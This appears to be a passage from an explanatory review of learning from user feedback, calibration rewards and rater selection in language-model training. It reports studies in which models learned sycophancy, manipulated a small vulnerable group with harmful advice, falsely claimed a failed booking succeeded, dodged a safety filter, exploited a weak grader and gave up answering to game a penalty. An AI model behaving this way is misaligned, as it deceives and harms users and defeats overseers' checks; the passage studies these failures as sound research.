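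OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the signals, but an invented example shows how an extra signal can change the outcome. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan. The older signals together score a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering answer at 0.6, while the signal from user verdicts scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user verdicts have a weight of 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68 because the older signals count for less, even though their scores are unchanged.

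OpenAI similarly believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. To show that the ratings were responsible, it would have had to train the same update without them and compare the two models. The accounts are good evidence that the update was sycophantic, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

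Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of behaviour had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

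The A/B tests could hardly have revealed the problem. OpenAI judges them by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. If users approve of flattery, a model trained partly on their approval will learn to flatter them, and it will do well on tests that measure how much users like it.

OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. The short notice also described a plan to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the feedback. Neither account says that OpenAI would stop training on user feedback.

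### A model that targets a few users

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when users' verdicts are the main reward, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained Llama on these verdicts with KTO, which learns from unpaired verdicts. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

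| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or question the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks |
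| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | Agree with even extreme opinions |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The researchers saw a similar rise in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone with a personal problem rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also varied the share of vulnerable users. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and made the others more independent. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful wishes, but kept giving everyone else proper advice.

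Such a small group can have this effect because the model can win its members' approval without losing anyone else's. Suppose two users in 100 approve only of harmful advice and the other 98 approve only of responsible advice. A model that treats everyone alike gets at most 98 approvals, while one that can tell the groups apart can get all 100. Training therefore favours telling them apart, however small the group, as long as the conversation contains a clue to which group the user is in and the model sometimes tries the harmful reply. The researchers got the same result when the clue was another difference in users' backgrounds rather than a description of the user as gullible.

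A model can tailor its answers to individual users more easily than to individual paid raters. It usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. Anthropic's early raters were a partial exception because they judged replies to their own messages, which could reveal something about them. A user's messages reveal much more, particularly if the chatbot can remember earlier conversations.

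Standard tests did not detect most of the harm. A model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored no differently from the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, the model did better on the tests but, even with safety data at 75% of the total, gave harmful advice on personal problems almost as often as before. A developer relying on those scores would have overestimated how much the safety data helped.

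Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also let the model avoid reporting the error, and the filter was less likely to recognise it as harmful.

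When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer, so this is poor evidence of an intention to manipulate.

The study used simulated users and instructed them to reward harmful answers. The researchers also describe their setup for advice on risky steps as unrealistic. The results therefore show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many users would. In the GPT-4o update, unlike in this experiment, OpenAI combined users' ratings with other rewards, and the resulting sycophancy was obvious enough for the company to notice within days. Behaviour aimed at one user in 50 would be much harder to find.

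### Finding feedback in written replies

Users who don't press a rating button often explain in their next message what they wanted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between the public and 25 language models. They read 223 conversations and found feedback in 77. The 101 cases consisted of 37 repeated or rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 18 complaints with a correction, 13 complaints without one and 9 expressions of praise. Users have more reason to correct the model than to thank it, because a correction may get them a better answer.

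In a comparable sample of 100 conversations from 2019, people gave feedback only 11 times, although the chatbot made 48 recorded errors. The researchers suggest that people expect more from newer models and talk to them more naturally.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat, a set of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users asked for another attempt and gave some feedback in 26.5% of the messages, and praised the answer in 1.25%. After the fifth turn, requests for another attempt with feedback made up 83%. Most conversations end long before that, so the users who give the most feedback are those who keep going despite being dissatisfied. The researchers expect people to explain more once they know that models learn from what they write.

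These totals depend on a program's ability to recognise feedback, which is often poor. In the conversations Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked by hand in their 2024 study, their language model marked 134 passages as feedback. Only 58 of these were right, and it missed 43 real cases. It marked about 174,000 passages across the full collection, and more than half of them would be mistakes at the same error rate. Some mistakes are debatable, because it can be hard to tell a complaint about a missing detail from a new question.

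In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers at New York University labelled the feedback in every user message after the first in 108 conversations, and tested how well GPT-4o-mini could detect it when given better instructions. About 61% of the messages the model marked as feedback did contain it, but the model found only 36% of all the feedback.

### Praise for the wrong answer

Correctly identified feedback can still be bad for training. The New York University researchers found that prompts whose answers received praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts. In the LMSYS examples they read, some users tried to get round a model's safety training and praised it when it complied. Fine-tuning on praised answers would reinforce that compliance. Shi and colleagues had assumed in 2022 that users meant well, but these users did not.

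The relationship between prompt quality and praise depends on why people use the models. Many LMSYS users came to test models, and the prompts that led to praise scored lowest in that collection on a standard measure of prompt quality. WildChat users had more everyday tasks, and praise tended to follow their best prompts. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback in either collection, since they made up less than 3% of answers.

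Careless feedback also causes errors. Jin and colleagues mention users who contradict their own earlier requests. Williams and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that someone could deliberately use feedback to train a model in harmful behaviour that appears only with that person's profile. Their experiment included no such attacker, but the model that targeted 2% of users shows how a behaviour could stay hidden from everyone else.

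### Three attempts to train on users' replies

In the earliest of the three results, training on answers that users had praised worked only slightly better than training on random conversations. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 8,400 praised answers. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's in 78% of comparisons, and a human judge did in 77%. The original had only been through pretraining, so almost any conversations would have made it a better chatbot. When the researchers trained it on the same number of random conversations instead, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the original's in 75% of comparisons, about three points fewer than with praised answers. Further training the praise-trained model with KTO, on praise and complaints together, brought its figure to 79%.

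The New York University researchers also used the content of complaints. They took conversations in which a user was dissatisfied and asked GPT-4o-mini to write a new answer, either from the original request alone or with the first answer and the complaint included. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 such answers. The table shows results with complaints from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written for the test, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers on both.

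| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as verdicts, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers from the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. When the complaints came from LMSYS, using them raised only one model's MT-Bench score and again lowered both models' WildBench scores. Training on new answers to random WildChat requests gave higher WildBench scores, 28.7 and 56.2, than any of the training data in the table. Much of the improvement over the starting models therefore came from copying GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, and knowing where users had complained added nothing on WildBench, the harder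 test.

Jin and colleagues at Meta reported clear gains in the same year. Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction, has Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its answer based on the user's reply. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training input also includes a persona, a short summary of what that user seems to like, drawn from earlier conversations. A reward model discards any rewrite that scores below the original, and a second filter removes other low-quality examples.

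In one test of the method, OpenAI's o3 read a user's earlier conversations and judged which of two answers that user would prefer, the trained model's or ChatGPT's original answer. The other two tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use prompts with no user history.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
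| Rewrites that ignore the user's reply | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that use the reply, with personas | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| General reward model only, no replies | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |

Training without the replies produced most of the gain. Using them added 5.7 points when the judge knew the user's history, and about one point or less on the other tests. A general reward model that used no replies did far better on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Ten people preferred the model trained on replies to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases, but they did not compare it with the model whose rewrites ignored the replies.

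The users' complaints in the experiment also may not apply to the answers they follow. The users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers replaced those with new ones written by Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text.

In a separate experiment on maths, simulated users told the model which step of a solution was wrong, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The errors came from a dataset that paid raters had labelled step by step, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary users. The researchers also did not test rewrites that the model made without being told which step was wrong.

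### Why the results differ

A user's reply can help a model fix one answer without teaching it how to answer the next user. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is the better answer for this person, but a model trained to give one in response to the first request would learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. The researchers had a language model judge whether feedback from real conversations should apply to all users with the same question. The model judged that it should in only 47.9% of cases, and a human checker agreed with 86% of the model's decisions.

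This could explain the losses on WildBench, where requests are detailed and a good answer follows them closely. The New York University researchers suggest that their training made models guess at unstated wishes. Meta's method avoids some of this problem because the persona specifies whose wishes the model is learning. If the persona describes a vegan user, the vegan recipe is the right answer to the first request.

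Filtering made an even larger difference in Meta's experiment. Without it, training on replies raised the score on the user-based test by 2.5 points and the average of the other two tests by 3.3. With filtering, Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 and 17.7 points, though their main results imply about 22 for each. But the filter relied on a reward model, so some of these gains came from its scores rather than from users. Meta also found that training on the contrast between the old and new answers worked better than fine-tuning on the new answer alone, which the New York University researchers had done.

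How much a reply adds also depends on the model rewriting the answer. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by swapping a cause and its effect or deleting an essential detail. They then asked two models to improve the answers, varying how much feedback they gave. The table shows the percentage of errors fixed, as judged by another language model.

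| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More specific feedback fixed more errors, and the smaller model gained most because it missed more errors without feedback. On 1,000 replies from real users, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. The New York University researchers had used a model much stronger than most of the models users had complained about, so it may have corrected many faults without help from the complaints.

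The results also depend on how researchers judge the answers. In the New York University comparison on LMSYS, a reward model scored the answer written with the complaint higher 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that language models overlook the improvements that users ask for. They selected cases with inserted errors that only the answer written with feedback had fixed, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between the two answers. It chose the fixed answer 80.9% of the time for Qwen's answers and 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model, apparently also had trouble detecting the errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not find unaided. The models also made more stylistic changes when they had no feedback, which may have made the judge more likely to choose those answers.

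On real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the answer marked as fixed in only 54% and 34% of cases. These figures are less reliable because the program that decided whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human checkers (0.24, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors). The program also gave answers credit for following the user's feedback, which is easier for a model that has read it.

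Biased judging probably can't explain the whole drop from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench, where the models answered new requests that nobody had complained about. The researchers in the 2026 study also revised individual answers without training any model, so they only expect the same bias to affect training and haven't tested this. A more direct test would be to train a model only on complaints that apply to every user, then have people who know the subject judge its first answers to new questions.

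## What can self-assessment contribute?

Few users explain what was wrong with an answer unless asked. A chatbot that could recognise its own bad answers could ask for feedback on them, or warn users that an answer was a guess. A rater's certainty is different from the model's, since a model may express justified doubt about an answer that the rater confidently approves.

### Asking for help when a conversation goes badly

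In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a "self-feeding" chatbot, which collects training examples from its own conversations. At each turn, it estimates its partner's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is above 0.5, the chatbot saves the partner's latest message as a reply to imitate. This works because both speakers in small talk have the same role, so either might ask about the other's pets.

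When the estimate is lower, the chatbot asks, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saves the answer. In later training, it learns to predict that answer from the conversation before the mistake, as in Weston's forward prediction, so the answers don't have to be usable as replies. In a sample of 200, 53% could be used word for word as replies, while the rest contained suggestions, instructions or several options. The researchers didn't edit any of the answers.

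The researchers trained the satisfaction estimate on chats in which crowdworkers scored an early version of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. They counted a 1 as dissatisfied and a 3 or more as satisfied, and left out the 2s to keep the groups distinct. The estimate relies heavily on the partner's reaction, such as "What are you talking about?", so it is partly implicit feedback.

A more obvious method would be to ask for help whenever the chatbot is uncertain what to say. The chatbot picks its replies by scoring a list of about 128,000 candidates, so a low top score, or a second-best score close to the top one, indicates uncertainty. Hancock and colleagues distrusted this signal because a poor model is likely to be poor at recognising its mistakes, and because close scores may mean that there are several good replies. For example, if someone mentions seafood, the chatbot could reasonably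 reply that it loves seafood or that fish is disgusting.

Their test supported these doubts. At the best threshold, flagging replies with a low top score caught 99% of those that had dissatisfied people, but 61% of the flagged replies had been fine. When at least half of the flagged replies had to be real mistakes, this method caught only 4% of the mistakes. The satisfaction estimate caught 84%, and 84% of the replies it flagged were real mistakes. However, it had the advantage of using the partner's reaction, so it could recognise a mistake only after the chatbot had made it.

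The table shows how often the chatbot, choosing from 20 candidate replies, picked the one a person had given. The columns differ in how many examples of conversation between people the chatbot started with.

| Examples added from the chatbot's conversations | 20,000 at the start | 131,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied partners | 35.4% | 45.0% |
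| 60,000 answers to the request for help | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |
| 32,000 of the chatbot's own well-received replies | 22.7% | 40.4% |

Learning from its own conversations raised the chatbot's score by 9.4 points with the small starting set and 1.6 points with the large one. On average, 20,000 answers to its request for help improved it about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied partners, probably because each answer addressed a mistake. Training the chatbot to imitate its own replies made it worse, even when its partner had seemed satisfied with them.

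The test measured how well the chatbot chose among replies, not whether people enjoyed talking to it. The partners were also crowdworkers, who may be more willing than ordinary users to say what the chatbot should have said, and whose reactions may have been easier to read. In 2022, Shi and colleagues found that the next message from a public user helped very little in identifying BlenderBot 3's bad replies.

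### How approval can inflate confidence

Current models can include a confidence level in their answers, such as 90%. This confidence is calibrated if 90% of the answers given with it are right. Researchers measure miscalibration by grouping a model's answers by stated confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

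In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence. They gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the answer was bad. Comparison data rarely includes confidence scores, so the reward models probably did not learn this preference from raters' reactions to such scores. They may instead have learned a more general preference for assertive answers, like the one Hosking and colleagues found among raters.

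This bias does more damage to calibration when the reward model rates responses that include confidence scores. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. When Llama 3 8B answered without writing out its reasoning, RLHF lowered its calibration error on four of six datasets. Accuracy also rose on all four, so high confidence was more often justified. The researchers then kept the same reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. After this training, calibration error was higher than before RLHF on five of the six datasets.

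The researchers tried two remedies. One was to train the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other was to remove the confidence score before the reward model saw the answer, and then calculate

reward = r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5)

where r is the reward model's score, the average is that of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 then earns 2.8 with 90% confidence and 1.4 with 20%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 20%.

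Both remedies gave Llama a lower calibration error than ordinary RLHF on all six datasets, with little change in accuracy. But on school maths problems, which Llama solved only 10% to 12% of the time without written reasoning, calibration error stayed above 0.80 with every method. The formula also never gives the highest reward to moderate confidence. For any answer that scores above average, claiming 100% confidence brings a higher reward than claiming 60%. And since the reward model's scores determine which answers count as good, a persuasive falsehood can still receive a higher reward when the model states it confidently.

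### A reward for honest confidence

Calibration needs a reward that is highest when the stated confidence equals the real chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared part is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950 as a way to assess forecasts. Suppose a model answers questions on which it has a 60% chance of being right:

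| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model's average reward is highest when it reports its confidence honestly, and overstating its confidence by 30 percentage points lowers that average as much as understating it by 30. If p is the chance of being right, the average reward for honest confidence is p², so the model can also increase its reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

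The point for a right answer is essential. Without it, a model that is right 60% of the time and honestly reports 60% confidence would average −0.24, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence would get a perfect score of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models learn to do this. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four of their datasets.

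The trick can also raise a model's reward even when right answers earn a point. If developers double the Brier penalty, a model that has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.12 if it tried, and 0 if it gave up. Tan and colleagues tested this on questions about a set of documents, some of which they had removed. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

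| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Right answers and Brier penalty | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Right answers and double Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Right answers and logarithmic penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so the model earns a higher reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. By the end of training with rewards that allowed this, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the double penalty, accuracy hardly changed on one set of maths problems and fell almost to zero on another, so testing on a single dataset can fail to reveal a flawed reward.

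Developers who want a model to say when it doesn't know can choose how confident it should be before it answers. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz, proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Damani and colleagues used the ordinary Brier penalty to reduce a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error on similar document questions to 0.03, compared with 0.37 when they rewarded only right answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without it. On six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on, the error was 0.21 with the penalty, 0.46 without it and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning. Calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions,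 but rewarding only right answers made it worse.

Other methods train the model's confidence separately from its answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward for the model's confidence in an answer it has already written, so the model has less opportunity to choose a wrong answer on purpose. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes the model by applying a version of the Brier score to the probabilities of the tokens that express confidence.

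In the experiments by Damani, Tan and their colleagues, a program graded the answers against known solutions. If raters graded them instead, the same formula would reward confidence that predicts approval. Suppose raters accept the distance explanation of the seasons 70% of the time and the tilt explanation 60% of the time. If the model predicts these rates accurately, the distance explanation earns an average reward of 0.49 and the tilt explanation 0.36. Training would then favour the false distance explanation, and the model's stated confidence of 70% would look perfectly calibrated when measured against the raters' verdicts.

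### Training a model to report its own faults

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get more detail than a confidence score, which does not identify what might be wrong with an answer. After the model answers, it receives a prompt for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

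In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with these numbers, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had tried to follow the pattern and failed.

A single reward for the answer and the confession would discourage a model from admitting faults, because it could lose points for a fault the grader would otherwise have missed. OpenAI therefore gives the confession its own reward, which depends only on honesty and never affects the reward for the answer. A separate reward model, not a person, grades the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of uncertainties. Grading the confession doesn't require a known solution. OpenAI argues that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that would convince the grader.

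The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases, including any in which it broke no instruction. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, so its answers scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the reward for honesty. This is encouraging for cases where graders can't reliably judge the answers, but OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation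 and data.

Confessions reveal faults but do not prevent them. They missed violations mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. A model that has learned only the mistaken explanation that Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons would therefore probably report that it had answered accurately. Confessions are better suited to detecting disobeyed instructions and shortcuts, where the evidence is in the conversation.

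### Turning a rater's certainty into a margin

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in which raters also marked their chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta then subtracted a margin from the winner's lead in the Bradley-Terry loss, as NVIDIA did a year later in its experiment on ratings and comparisons.

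Meta tried two sets of margins. The table shows the loss when the winner is already 1 point ahead.

| Rater's choice | Small margin | Loss | Large margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.69 | 3 | 2.13 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.54 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |

With the large margins, the push to widen the winner's lead is 0.88 for a choice marked "significantly better" and 0.27 for one marked "unsure". An unsure choice therefore still trains the reward model to favour the winner, but less strongly.

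Meta found that margins could make its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two answers were clearly different. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin because it helped less as the data grew. NVIDIA found no benefit from adding a margin in its experiment. Lambert notes that margins remain common in variants of direct preference optimisation, some of which take them from a reward model's scores rather than from raters.

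Meta's scale also combines certainty with the size of the difference. A rater who knows that two answers are almost equally good and a rater who doesn't understand either one would both pick the last option. Someone who is certain that one answer is slightly better can't express that certainty. To use certainty as feedback, developers would have to ask about it separately.

### Does a rater's certainty track accuracy?

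The evidence from Llama 2 is indirect. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had called the chosen response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the rater had picked the last option (chance is 50%). For safety, the figures were 94.3% and 55.3%. Raters also agreed with one another more often when the answers were clearly different. Strong preferences are therefore easier to predict and more widely shared, but they can still be wrong, as they would be if every rater believed the distance explanation.

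Researchers could test raters' certainty directly by having them compare answers to questions with known solutions and state how sure they are of each choice, then checking whether choices made with 90% certainty were right 90% of the time. A search found no study that did this with raters of dialogue models, though one may exist. Developers could also pay raters according to their Brier scores on such questions, so that raters would earn the most by reporting their certainty honestly.

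Raters may also be unaware of how weak their opinions are. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer questions about values without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot. They studied two datasets used for RLHF and found that raters' inconsistencies followed patterns, so more data would not simply average them out. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful. Checking raters' consistency could reveal uncertainty that they don't report, but consistency, like agreement, doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a rater can repeat the same mistake every time.

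If raters' certainty tracked their accuracy, it could be very useful. Suppose three raters are each 60% sure that the distance explanation of the seasons is better, and a fourth is 90% sure that the tilt explanation is. A majority vote would choose distance. If all four are right as often as they claim, and their errors are independent, the fourth rater's judgement gives odds of 9 to 1 for tilt. Each of the other three judgements divides these odds by 1.5, which leaves 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that tilt is better.

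This works only if the three mistaken raters know they are partly guessing. If each is 90% sure, the same calculation gives odds of 81 to 1 for distance. They probably learned the same misconception, so their errors aren't independent either, and the calculation counts one mistake three times.

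## How much does the rater's expertise matter?

Subject knowledge, skill in judging and care are separate qualities in a rater. For example, a rater may misjudge an answer about the seasons because they don't know that the tilt of Earth's axis causes seasons. Another may know this but be swayed by a confident tone, or be tired and stop reading halfway.

A lack of time or care calls for a different remedy from a lack of skill. In 2022, Bai and colleagues noted that Anthropic's raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Anyone could have found this fault by clicking the link, so more time or more careful raters might have helped. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, the problem was skill. The 70 full-time crowdworkers and the researchers disagreed about what makes an answer harmful, for example whether an incorrect answer should count. Replacing the oversimplified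 criteria raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months, as the crowdworkers learned to apply the researchers' standard, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

Gaps in raters' knowledge are harder to fix. Raters can look up a fact they know they lack, but a rater who is sure that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons has no reason to check.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose raters

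In early experiments, researchers and hired raters often disagreed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters choosing the best of four texts agreed with the researchers 44% of the time on one task and 38% on summaries. Guessing would give 25% on both. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI hired mostly people with degrees, gave them a paid trial and checked their work by hand. These raters spent about 10 minutes on each comparison and agreed with the researchers 74% of the time.

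For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and chose them largely for agreement with its own researchers. In the screening test described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had already judged, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech. The test did not cover knowledge of subjects such as medicine or physics, and OpenAI told raters to skip tasks that required expertise they lacked.

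The same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic instead invited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check than judgment. Raters mostly followed their own idea of what was helpful or harmful. Anthropic hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

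Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. The raters' accuracy can't be calculated from this figure alone, because the researchers may have made mistakes too. The raters were right about 63% of the time if the researchers were always right, but if both groups made mistakes equally often and independently, each was right about 75% of the time.

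OpenAI's method assumes that its researchers' judgement is the right standard. If the researchers believed the distance explanation, the test would favour candidates who shared the mistake. Anthropic's method assumes that good writers tend to have good judgement, and that individual errors will cancel out.

Screening did not make OpenAI's raters more consistent. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The raters' preferences were fairly general, though. Reward models trained on the choices of four-fifths of the raters predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining raters' choices 69.6% of the time. But people outside the training group can share its misconceptions, so this result doesn't show that the preferences were correct.

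Raters can also give a model an unwanted habit by following their instructions well. OpenAI told its raters to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. It is not known whether OpenAI still selects raters the same way. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 and later work.

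Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to choose raters depends on what their judgements are for. If raters stand in for developers who have no time to judge every answer, it is sensible to test whether they agree with the developers. If developers want evidence about facts, they should choose people who know the subject. If raters decide on behalf of the public, they should be a representative sample, and developers shouldn't expect them to agree with each other. Coyne recommends dividing the work accordingly. For example, a developer could ask physicists whether the seasons answer is true, trained staff whether it fits the company's style, and members of the public whether an answer about abortion is acceptable.

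### What more raters can and cannot fix

Developers can ask several people to judge the same answer and go with the majority. If three raters make independent judgements and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three are right, and the second the case where exactly two are.

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
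|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | over 99% |
| 45% | 43% | about 16% |

Adding raters to a vote makes the majority's belief more likely to win, even if that belief is the distance explanation. Voting may not improve accuracy even when each rater is right 70% of the time, if their mistakes aren't independent. If they all know the same 70% of the facts and share the same misconceptions about the rest, the majority vote will also be right 70% of the time, however many raters there are.

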